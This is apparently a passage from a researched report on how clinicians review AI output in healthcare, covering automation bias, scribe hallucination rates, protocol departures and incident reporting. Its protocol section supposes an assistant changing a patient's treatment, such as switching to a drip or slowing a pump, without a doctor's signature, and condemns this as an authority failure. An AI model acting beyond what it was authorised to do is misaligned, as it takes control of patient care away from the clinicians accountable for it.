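The workflow was also partly at fault. The summariser evidently had the competence to recognise the mistake and the authority to correct it, so more training would have made little difference. But the summariser had no protection from ordinary interruptions, and staff in a general practice are interrupted all day. On Noble's account, one wrong save put the uncorrected summary into the record. The software could have discarded the original once someone started editing it, or asked for confirmation before saving a version without the edits. A simple check against a list of real hospitals would have flagged Health City.

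The claim that the error was a "one-off" is much harder to defend. The error came to light because it triggered a letter, the patient knew that he didn't have diabetes, and a nurse thought to ask. If an 80-year-old with six real diagnoses had a false one added to their record, it might have stayed there for years. The practice could know that the case was unique only by comparing a good sample of its other AI summaries with the original documents, and Noble's published replies mention no such comparison.

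Patients have also found errors made by other tools. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, warned that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients were often the ones who noticed, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage. Scribes are a different kind of product from Annie, so these reports don't establish that the London practice had other false summaries, but they make it unwise to assume it had none.

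### Trials of wrong advice

The London summariser noticed the error, but reviewers often miss such errors, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

Training clinicians is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers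 without knowing which group they came from.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The effect on the altered cases was probably larger than these averages. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three. Scores fell even though only about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

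The trial doesn't establish that these physicians would have done better without AI, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked alone. Part of the 14-point difference comes from help that the second group didn't get. The researchers also made half the recommendations wrong, far more than a doctor would normally see. It isn't clear which way this biases the result, though frequent errors might make people more suspicious and so be easier to catch than rare ones. The age of the model matters less, since the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

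Experience protects clinicians from wrong AI output somewhat better than a course does. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms when the AI was wrong.

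Other experiments have found much less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, found a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not detectably change the rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI output caused harm in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%).

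That last figure is low mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction in 120 readings, and about one in ten of those led to this kind of harm. That rate is still far better than the mammography result, but a hospital that wants to know how well its reviewers work should divide by the number of wrong outputs, because dividing by all outputs mostly measures the model's accuracy.

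These experiments are about diagnosis, but much of what clinicians review in hospitals is notes. Only 11 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed concerned documentation or administration. A doctor proofreading a note about a patient they have just seen may do better than a doctor diagnosing an unfamiliar patient from a written case, or may pay less attention.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

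A rough calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. The VA inspectors cited a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations major. Those figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), for which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from mock consultations. A hallucination was a statement that the transcript didn't support, and 1.47% of the sentences contained one.

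If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and 44% of those hallucinations are major, 100 notes of 30 sentences each would contain about 19 major hallucinations. A reviewer who catches 80% of them would leave about four. At that rate, a hospital that writes 1,000 notes a day would file about 40 major hallucinations daily in notes signed by clinicians.

Of the 191 hallucinations, the doctors classed 82 as fabrications, like Health City, and 56 as negations, which mostly contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. A negation may be harder to spot, because the right symptom or drug is in the note and only the "no" is wrong.

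The 450 notes contained 286 major omissions, compared with 84 major hallucinations. A smaller share of omissions than of hallucinations were major, but there were far more omissions overall. The table applies the same 80% catch rate to both, and includes the two best of the 18 combinations of prompt and workflow that Asgari and colleagues tried.

| Major errors per 100 notes | Hallucinations before review | Hallucinations after review | Omissions before review | Omissions after review |
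|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 combinations | 19 | 4 | 64 | 13 |
| Experiment 8 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| Experiment 11 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The overall averages overstate the errors to expect from a well-designed tool. One failed experiment produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, and no sensible hospital would have used that version. But the two best rows come from only 25 notes each, so a zero there is weak evidence of a low error rate.

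The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and it seems generous for omissions. If reviewers caught only 40% of omissions, 38 major omissions per 100 notes would remain in the first row. A hospital could measure its own rate by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its clinicians find.

Newer figures don't suggest the problem has gone away. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. It had one AI model, Claude Opus 5, look for errors, then told that model and a second one, GPT-5.5, to reject every finding they defensibly could. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% still had at least one verified failure. The failures were concentrated in allergies, drugs and invented patient identities. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations.

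The scribes had no access to a patient record, which a hospital system would often supply. The rate was 24.8% after excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented. An independent clinician upheld all 12 findings that Fox and colleagues submitted for checking, so most of the failures are probably real.

However, the rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to the AI reviewer, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Comparing their figure with the 1.47% from 2025, which counts sentences and covers only hallucinations, is therefore risky. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

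Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians without such help found them in 6.2%. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians identified only about a quarter of the faulty notes. The reviewer probably made some mistakes, and some of what it flagged may have been trivial, but an 80% detection rate still looks optimistic for a busy clinician.

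### The case against the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) argues against relying on this kind of review. It describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer has gone untreated and the doctor may be liable.

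This endocrinologist has the source material, competence and authority to reject the advice, but the penalty for doing so distorts the decision. The doctor bears most of the burden of rejecting the advice, while most of the burden of accepting it falls on the patient, so a doctor who is unsure has a reason to order the biopsy.

According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, regulators in the US and Europe and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician review, but this recommendation rests on a "fragile assumption". Clinicians who are already short of time and attention would have to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. They conclude that review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. A Lancet article by Abulibdeh and colleagues, which HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises, likewise describes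 much of this oversight as symbolic.

The trials support the critique of review as a failsafe, but they don't show that review is useless. A check that misses one error in five still stops the other four, and most of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed found benefits when clinicians and AI worked together. In the thyroid example, the AI may have detected a real cancer. Having to give a reason for dismissing the warning might make the doctor look at the nodule again, which would be worth two minutes.

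A different criticism is that the clinician may make the result worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that, on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors who have access to the same AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which doctors working with a model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

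That criticism may be right about well-specified diagnostic puzzles, and it will probably get stronger as the models improve. But in a written case, somebody has already collected and checked the facts. On a ward, the reviewer may be the only one who knows that the weight in the chart is last year's, or that the patient had tonsillitis. A hospital that removed the reviewer would need another way to catch such errors.

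### Redesigning the check

Preston and colleagues propose that the hospital design review as a safety-critical task. The hospital would decide when the review happens, how long it may take, what information the reviewer sees, and how to resolve a conflict between the note and the orders. Training and professional accountability would still have a role, but they can't make up for a workflow that leaves no time to check.

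Part of that design is matching the effort to the risk. Nobody can read every line of every draft with equal care, and a wrong dose matters more than a clumsy sentence. For notes, the findings of Fox and colleagues suggest starting with allergies and drugs. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan, which contains instructions for other people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes directing reviewers to rare, atypical or urgent cases, and to outputs with warning signs, such as a citation that doesn't support the claim or an answer that changes when the model runs again. The warning signs are essential because rules based on the patient alone would not have flagged the summary for the young man with tonsillitis, whose case was neither rare nor urgent.

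Hospitals can also record why clinicians accept or reject AI suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that software log disagreements between clinicians and the AI for quality review. The log could reveal that clinicians keep rejecting the same bad suggestion. But requiring a reason only for rejections would further discourage clinicians from rejecting suggestions. For risky decisions, a hospital could ask for a brief reason, perhaps from a short list, for both acceptances and rejections, and have a colleague check a sample of the accepted suggestions.

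The most direct protection against automation bias is to have clinicians form a judgement before they see the model's. Amoei and colleagues propose recording that judgement in every case and sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. A model's second opinion may also add little if the model has already seen the clinician's. In a later analysis of 58 cases from one trial, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first.

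Having a second clinician review every disagreement between the first clinician and the model would take a lot of clinician time. In an invented example, Amoei and colleagues suppose that out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. The second clinician would have to review at least 140 cases. The 15 shared errors are more worrying, because nobody calls the second clinician when the first clinician and the model agree on the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), so they are a weaker check on each other than their separate error rates suggest.

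Having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the AI's output works better for doses and scans than for notes, because a doctor who has already written the note doesn't need an AI scribe. As a compromise, the doctor could jot down the allergies, drug changes and plan before reading the AI's draft, then check the draft against that list.

Another approach is to show the evidence behind each proposed diagnosis or order. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Decision2Care, an agent that gives a probability for every option at each step and logs the information it used. For one patient with abdominal pain, the logged probability of a clot in the lungs was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can remove a result, run the case again in seconds and see whether the decision changes.

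The agent diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past emergency admissions correctly, while agents built on language models scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. In the four cases where it was confident but wrong, Bao and colleagues traced the decision to a single imaging report. Such tracing is very useful for investigating an error afterwards, but they did not test whether it helps a doctor catch the error in time. Earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt that it does. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

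A simpler display has done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

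The traffic light shows a reviewer with little time where to look. However, the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green, giving the doctor another reason to sign despite the error.

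## Judging departures from protocol

A doctor may depart from protocol by rejecting an AI assistant's advice or by accepting it. A departure can harm a patient or save one, so a hospital needs a way to judge departures that doesn't depend on whether the assistant agreed or how the patient fared.

### One patient, four situations

Under her hospital's protocol, the woman with the clot should receive 80 mg of enoxaparin once a day. Suppose she also had a bleeding stomach ulcer last week, which the protocol doesn't cover. A doctor might reasonably prefer a heparin drip, because if she starts to bleed again, the drip can be stopped and its effect will wear off within hours.

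| Situation | In her case | When it is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant departs by itself | It switches her to the drip and nobody signs | Always, unless the hospital has authorised it to make that change |
| A clinician departs on the assistant's advice | It suggests the drip and the doctor orders it | If the doctor has no reason that holds for this patient |
| A clinician rejects advice that matched the protocol | It suggests 80 mg and the doctor orders the drip | If the doctor has no reason that holds for this patient |
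| Both follow the protocol | It suggests 80 mg, the doctor signs, and she bleeds | If somebody could have known about the ulcer and made an exception |

It is an authority failure for an assistant to order a drip without a doctor's signature, even if the drip is the right treatment. The same software could make a worse choice for the next patient, and nobody would have a chance to stop it. An assistant that only suggests the drip hasn't departed from protocol, because its suggestion is a draft until a doctor adopts it.

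When the assistant and the doctor both follow the protocol, a hospital that reviews only departures from it will miss the case. The doctor also has a ready defence, since the software matched the written procedure.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

Safety specialists distinguish several ways people depart from a procedure, because each needs a different remedy. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, separates errors, which people don't intend, from violations, which they do.

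A doctor who means to click "once a day" but clicks "twice a day" has made a slip. Forgetting to order the next kidney test is a lapse. A doctor who chooses twice a day, believing the kidney rule covers only dialysis patients, has made a mistake, because the doctor carried out the plan as intended but the plan was wrong. The nurse who knew about the pharmacist's check and skipped it committed a violation.

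Slips happen in familiar work that people do without much thought. Training can't eliminate them, but a better menu might prevent many. Training is more useful against mistakes. To prevent violations, a hospital has to find out why people break the rule. Most of them mean well, and many face a badly designed task. HSE also warns that people often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

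Rule-based mistakes come from applying a familiar rule badly or where it doesn't fit. *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis* found that junior doctors' treatment errors were commonly of this kind, such as choosing the wrong type or rate of intravenous fluid.

There are also different kinds of violation. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) describes 31 violations, collected in interviews with 24 people who worked in community pharmacies in England and Wales. It classes 14 as routine, meaning shortcuts that staff take regularly, such as dispensing from unsigned prescriptions. Eight were situational, meaning staff couldn't see how to get the job done within the rules, usually because the pharmacy was short-staffed. Five were exceptional, meaning they happened in rare or urgent circumstances, and four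 were attempts to get round a rule that seemed too restrictive.

A pharmacist working alone in a crowded shop skipped part of the accuracy check and handed over 500 mg tablets of metformin, a diabetes drug, instead of 850 mg. The pharmacist then closed the shop and rang the area manager, and a second pharmacist arrived two hours later. Closing was safer than continuing to skip the checks, but a pharmacist should be able to get help without having to close the shop.

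A record showing only that somebody did not follow a procedure can leave out most of these differences. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*, which predates today's assistants, covers 2,563 incidents around the time of surgery. Staff reported 1,194 causes that concerned a written procedure. In 702 of these, somebody had not followed it. In the other 492, the staff didn't know the procedure, couldn't get at it, or found it missing, incomplete or unclear, so it would make little sense to discipline anyone for those.

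### Whether a colleague would have done the same

In a just culture, staff can report errors without fearing unfair blame, but the organisation still acts against recklessness. NHS England's *Being fair tool*, published in May 2025, turns this principle into a series of questions. A hospital may use it only if an investigation of the wider system has raised concerns about one person's conduct, and its patient safety and workforce teams must use it together.

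The teams first apply the substitution test by asking whether colleagues with similar experience and qualifications would have done the same in similar circumstances. If so, the hospital should normally keep looking for causes in the system. If not, the teams check whether the person had the same training as those colleagues, whether they themselves have considered the person's background, and whether supervision was adequate.

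The teams next apply the foresight test, asking whether an agreed protocol applied and whether it was workable and reflected accepted practice. They normally consider recklessness or intent to harm only after this test, and then the person's health and any mitigating circumstances.

If most nurses on the ward take enoxaparin from the cabinet whenever the pharmacy is slow, the nurse who skipped the check passes the substitution test, and the hospital should examine the pharmacy's staffing and the cabinet's lock. If the other nurses always wait, and the pharmacy usually answers within the hour, the nurse has more to explain.

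Passing the test means only that singling out this nurse would be unfair. It doesn't make skipping the check safe, because a whole ward can share a dangerous habit. Automation bias makes this limit more important, since most of a doctor's colleagues might have accepted the same bad advice from an AI assistant.

### What carries over to software

An investigator can ask the nurse why she skipped the check, but an assistant has no intentions to assess. A language model asked why it recommended a dose generates new text, which may not describe how it arrived at the recommendation. The terms "recklessness" and "violation" therefore do not fit its output, and disciplining it would achieve nothing. Both terms still apply to people, so if an engineer configured the assistant to skip a step in the protocol, the hospital can ask what the engineer knew and intended.

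The foresight test also works well for departures from protocol. The hospital can check whether the assistant had access to the protocol and had the facts needed to apply it, and whether the protocol made sense for this patient.

The substitution test has to be adapted by running the same case again, first on the same version with the same inputs and then on other models. One repeat isn't enough. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran a language model ten times on each patient's record to look for unsafe prescribing. When the first run flagged a patient, 96.4% of repeats did too, but when the first run found nothing to act on, only 62.9% of repeats gave the same result.

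An investigator who reran one of those unflagged cases only once might therefore get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the original output was a one-off. Rerunning the case 20 or 50 times would let the hospital estimate how often the assistant would make the same recommendation to similar patients.

### The NHS medication reviews

Normand and colleagues wanted to know how the model failed as well as how often. They selected 300 patients from the coded health records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. One hundred met at least one fixed rule for risky prescribing, and another 100 were similarly complex but met none. The remaining 100 also met none, and the model had flagged half of them. The researchers excluded 23 of the 300 because of data problems.

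The model, gpt-oss-120b, listed each patient's medication problems and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then judged its answers. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. But it got all the problems and the remedy right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five categories.

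| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts were uncertain | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist |
| Applying guidance without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how British care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, though the patient needed both to make up the dose |
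| Factual errors | 25 | Believing that a brand of angina drug contained clopidogrel |
| Unsafe steps towards the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

An 80-year-old woman had heart failure, coronary disease and kidney disease. She had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other drugs nine months earlier. Stopping each one departed from standard guidance, and the model recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought stopping them was appropriate end-of-life planning.

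Normand and colleagues conclude that failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by six to one (153 to 25). They count 30 failures about British practice as contextual, but attribute them to a gap in the model's knowledge. If those 30 are counted as missing knowledge instead, the ratio falls to about two to one (123 to 55). Either way, a better drug reference would not fix most of the failures.

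The model saw no free-text clinical notes, so it often had no way to learn what a patient wanted or why a doctor had stopped a drug. It was also instructed to recommend a definite action and not just refer the patient to a specialist, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to its overconfidence.

But the instructions also told the model to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, to expect deliberate duplicates and to tolerate minor departures from guidelines in stable patients. It still made all three kinds of error. A hospital shouldn't assume that a sentence in a prompt will make an assistant recognise exceptions.

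The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if somebody had followed the advice without further review, and that 43.5% would have caused mild harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. A single clinician made these judgements after seeing the model's answers, which probably made the model look better than it was. But this was an open model from August 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

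### Conditions for a justified departure

A departure from protocol is justified if there is a reason for it specific to the patient, the person who decides on it is entitled to do so, it is recorded at the time, and someone follows up.

A fact about the patient does not always justify departing from protocol. One man in the NHS study was 68, had a raised creatinine (a sign of weak kidneys) and took 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. The model recommended a lower dose because of his kidneys. The guideline requires a further criterion, such as age over 80 or weight under 60 kg, and he met neither. A lower dose would have protected him less against clots without a good reason, even though the recommendation looked carefully fitted to him.

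Not everyone with a good reason to depart from protocol has the authority to do so. One of the exceptional violations that Jones and colleagues collected was dispensing expired controlled drugs to a dying patient who needed them urgently. The motive is hard to object to, but a pharmacist can't waive a legal requirement in the way a doctor can vary a suggested dose, so the pharmacist should first try to reach the prescriber or another pharmacy. If neither can help in time, many people would forgive the pharmacist for dispensing the drugs, but the pharmacist would still lack the authority to do it.

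In an emergency, the record may have to wait a few minutes. A record written after the patient has died is much less useful, because the writer knows the outcome and has a motive to justify the departure. The record also has to be where the next reader will look. In the NHS study, a 95-year-old man had two similar blood pressure drugs on his list, with an annotation that one was a substitute while the other was out of stock. The model overlooked the annotation and warned of a dangerous duplication, as a hurried doctor could have done.

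Follow-up has to come early enough to change what happens. Staff at one pharmacy said that on busy days they sent out medicines before the pharmacist had checked that they suited the patients, then checked the prescriptions in a batch at the end of the day. By then a patient could have taken the first dose. A late check may help with the next dose, but it doesn't justify sending out the medicine unchecked.

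### Less fluid for a patient with heart failure

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder test because both the protocol and a departure from it can kill. Blood pressure may fall so low that the organs get too little blood, and staff infuse salt solution into a vein to raise the pressure. If the heart pumps weakly, the fluid can back up into the lungs.

Suppose a hospital's protocol requires 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours, which is 2,400 mL for an 80 kg patient. The patient has heart failure, and the assistant proposes giving 500 mL and then examining the patient before giving more.

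The current international guideline is less strict than this protocol. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) "suggest" giving at least 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours to patients with septic shock or poor blood flow from sepsis. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, tell clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the initial volume, and call for frequent reassessment. They also consider such suggestions less suitable for rigid enforcement. A hospital that makes this suggestion mandatory will therefore count as departures some decisions that the guideline allows.

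Even the recommended volume can change with the patient's build. For people with a body mass index above 30, the guideline allows an adjusted or ideal weight. If the patient weighed 80 kg but were 1.5 m tall, its table would give 1,900 mL. An assistant that proposed this amount would be following the guideline, but a protocol based on actual weight would make that volume look 500 mL too low.

The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine co-sponsors this guideline, but its own guideline suggests "up to" 30 mL/kg. An initial 500 mL is within that limit. Experts evidently disagree about the default, so a hospital has to specify which guideline is in force before it can decide whether anyone has departed from it.

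Heart failure alone is a weak reason to give less fluid. Prescott and colleagues cite an analysis of emergency patients in which those who did not get 30 mL/kg within three hours were more likely to die, including those with heart failure. They add that harm from fluid generally occurs at much larger volumes, such as more than 50 mL/kg, which would be over 4,000 mL here. This evidence is observational, and doctors may have given less fluid to the most fragile patients, which would make low volumes look more dangerous than they are. No trial has assigned patients to different initial volumes.

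SCCM's online *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) lists heart failure as a factor in deciding how much more fluid to give after the first 30 mL/kg. To justify stopping well before 30 mL/kg, the doctor needs evidence that this patient isn't tolerating the fluid.

| Condition | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | After 500 mL, the lungs crackle and oxygen levels fall | The chart contains an old code for heart failure, which a later scan ruled out |
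| Person | The senior doctor on duty orders the smaller volume | The assistant slows the pump by itself |
| Record | The doctor notes the reason within minutes | The doctor writes a reason after the patient deteriorates |
| Follow-up | Staff recheck every 15 minutes and start a drug to raise blood pressure if needed | Nobody looks again until the shift changes |

A single entry from the right-hand column makes the departure unjustified. A doctor who stops the fluid because the lungs are filling has a good reason, but if nobody checks the patient again for three hours, the doctor has still left the patient with dangerously low blood pressure.

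If the patient recovers, that is weak evidence that the smaller volume was right, and a death doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong. If, for example, 80% of such patients survive with the full volume and 75% with the smaller one, the smaller volume is the worse choice, yet most patients who get it will survive. Survival is only about 1.07 times as likely with the full volume (0.80 ÷ 0.75), and a trial would need roughly 1,100 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

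Hospitals should judge a decision to depart from protocol by what the doctor knew or could have found out at the time. Outcomes become informative when a hospital collects many similar cases, and it can use the doctors' written reasons to tell which cases are similar.

### A nurse who refused

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a similar decision that Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, faced a few years ago. He was helping in an emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused. A doctor overheard the argument and took over.

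Hart examined the patient and found a reason specific to her for departing from the protocol. As a nurse, he could refuse to give a treatment he thought dangerous but couldn't order a different one, so the departure was properly authorised only when the doctor stepped in. Neither published account describes a record or any follow-up.

The accounts also disagree about the treatment. According to Scientific American, the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, instead of fluids. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports a slow infusion of fluid. If it was dopamine, that may have been a second departure, since the current guideline strongly recommends norepinephrine over dopamine for septic shock. The analysis that found more deaths among patients who got too little fluid included people with end-stage kidney disease. Hart was right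 to stop and ask, but nobody can know from this one case whether the full volume would have harmed the patient.

The hospital's arrangement was weakest in how it handled Hart's objection. The charge nurse repeated the protocol, and the decision reached a doctor only because one was standing nearby. If the hospital had required any objection to a sepsis alert to go straight to a prescriber, the decision would not have depended on chance.

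National Nurses United, the largest American nursing union, wants nurses who disregard automated advice to be protected from discipline, according to Euronews. A blanket guarantee would also protect a nurse who dismissed a correct alert without looking at the patient. A guarantee limited to nurses who examine the patient, give a reason and call a prescriber at once would still cover Hart, and would be much easier for a hospital to accept.

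### How often the exception is right

Protocols and alerts help on average, so an exception needs a reason. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial of 60,055 patients in which hospital wards introduced an electronic alert along with staff education and feedback, and deaths in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15% in relative terms. The alert used a simple bedside score, with no AI. Language models can help in the same way. Normand and colleagues summarise a trial of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, in which clinicians with an assistant based on GPT-4o made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

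The NHS study also gives a rough measure of how often a clinician disagrees with a fixed rule. Of 73 patients whom the prescribing rules had flagged, the clinician thought 22 (30%) didn't need the change the rule implied. But 20 of those 22 had another problem that needed attention, so dismissing their alerts without examining the rest of the record would have been a mistake.

The clinician agreed with warnings from some rules much more often than others, upholding all nine about anti-inflammatory painkillers in patients with a peptic ulcer but only five of ten about missing liver tests in patients on methotrexate. These numbers are small and come from one person, but the pattern is plausible because some rules have far more legitimate exceptions than others. If doctors reject half of one rule's warnings and keep logging the same reason, the hospital should consider adding that exception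 to the protocol.

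## Getting events reported and reading the collected reports

A hospital can spot a bad rule by logging why doctors reject warnings, but it relies on incident reports to find most other failures. Suppose a nurse opens the hospital's reporting form the morning after the woman with the blood clot bleeds. The form has fields for when and where the event happened, how badly it hurt the patient and what kind of event it was. The nurse picks "medication" and then "wrong frequency" from the menus and adds a few lines about the enoxaparin. A patient safety manager reads the report, perhaps changes the category, and sends a copy to a state or national database. The report is accurate but omits that an AI assistant suggested the dose.

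### How the assistant disappears from the record

Staff can't report an error they haven't noticed. Raj Ratwani, who directs the human factors centre at MedStar Health, an American hospital system, describes simulations in which physicians used AI drafts to answer patients' messages. When the draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

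A nurse who notices a wrong dose may not know that software was involved, because a doctor signed the order and it looks like every other order on the ward. Notes have the same problem, and searching the records afterwards doesn't help either, since the VA Office of Inspector General found that the VA has no way to identify which records its staff created with AI.

The form may also lack an option for naming AI as a cause. The VA shares its reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, part of the Department of Defense. In 2025 the VA's patient safety centre asked the agency to add AI to the system's drop-down list of causes, but the two had made no formal decision when the inspectors asked. A reporter who suspected the assistant could still mention it in the free text, if they thought to do so.

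Finally, safety managers often categorize an event by what happened to the patient, and the AI lead at the VA's patient safety centre told the inspectors that they may never identify the tool's part in it. The woman's case would then be grouped with all the other bleeds in patients on blood thinners, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The AI lead called the problem "very tricky" and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

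These obstacles add to those that keep ordinary events out of the official figures. According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, more than 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never reach the official records. Events that involve devices go unreported because staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where people don't report things, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services at one centre, adds that reporters weigh the risk to themselves.

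Authority failures are probably the hardest to report, because a decision that nobody made leaves very little record, while a wrong dose is visible on the chart. A pharmacist who noticed the dose and let it pass would have to report that they said nothing, and may not think of that as an event at all. A check that the hospital never assigned is hard to report for a similar reason, since no particular person failed to do it.

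### Three searches with different answers

The VA inspectors searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Lack of use is unlikely to explain this, because a discussion site for the chat tool VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days from October 2025. Many of them may have used the tool only for office work, but clinicians were also sharing prompts for writing notes.

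The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) describes a similar search of Pennsylvania's state database, which found very few reports that named AI as a cause or contributing factor. In most reports that involved AI, staff had used it to prevent or detect a problem. Often it had found something on an image that a human reader missed. In other reports, it warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed, but nobody reached the patient before the fall. A keyword search would count that fall as an AI event, even though the warning was correct.

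In one of the few reported events attributed to AI, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were slow to identify an urgent finding. Each notification may have been accurate, so a reporting form that covered only incorrect output could have missed this event. An investigator would also want to know who had approved the new program and its settings.

ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, got a very different answer in 2026 by directly surveying 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

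All three findings can be true, because the VA and Pennsylvania searches counted written reports, while ECRI counted people. A respondent who saw even one wrong output in a year fell into the 31%, so as few as 38 wrong outputs could produce that figure. Clinicians may never have reported most of those outputs, since a clinician who corrects a draft has little reason to fill in a form about it.

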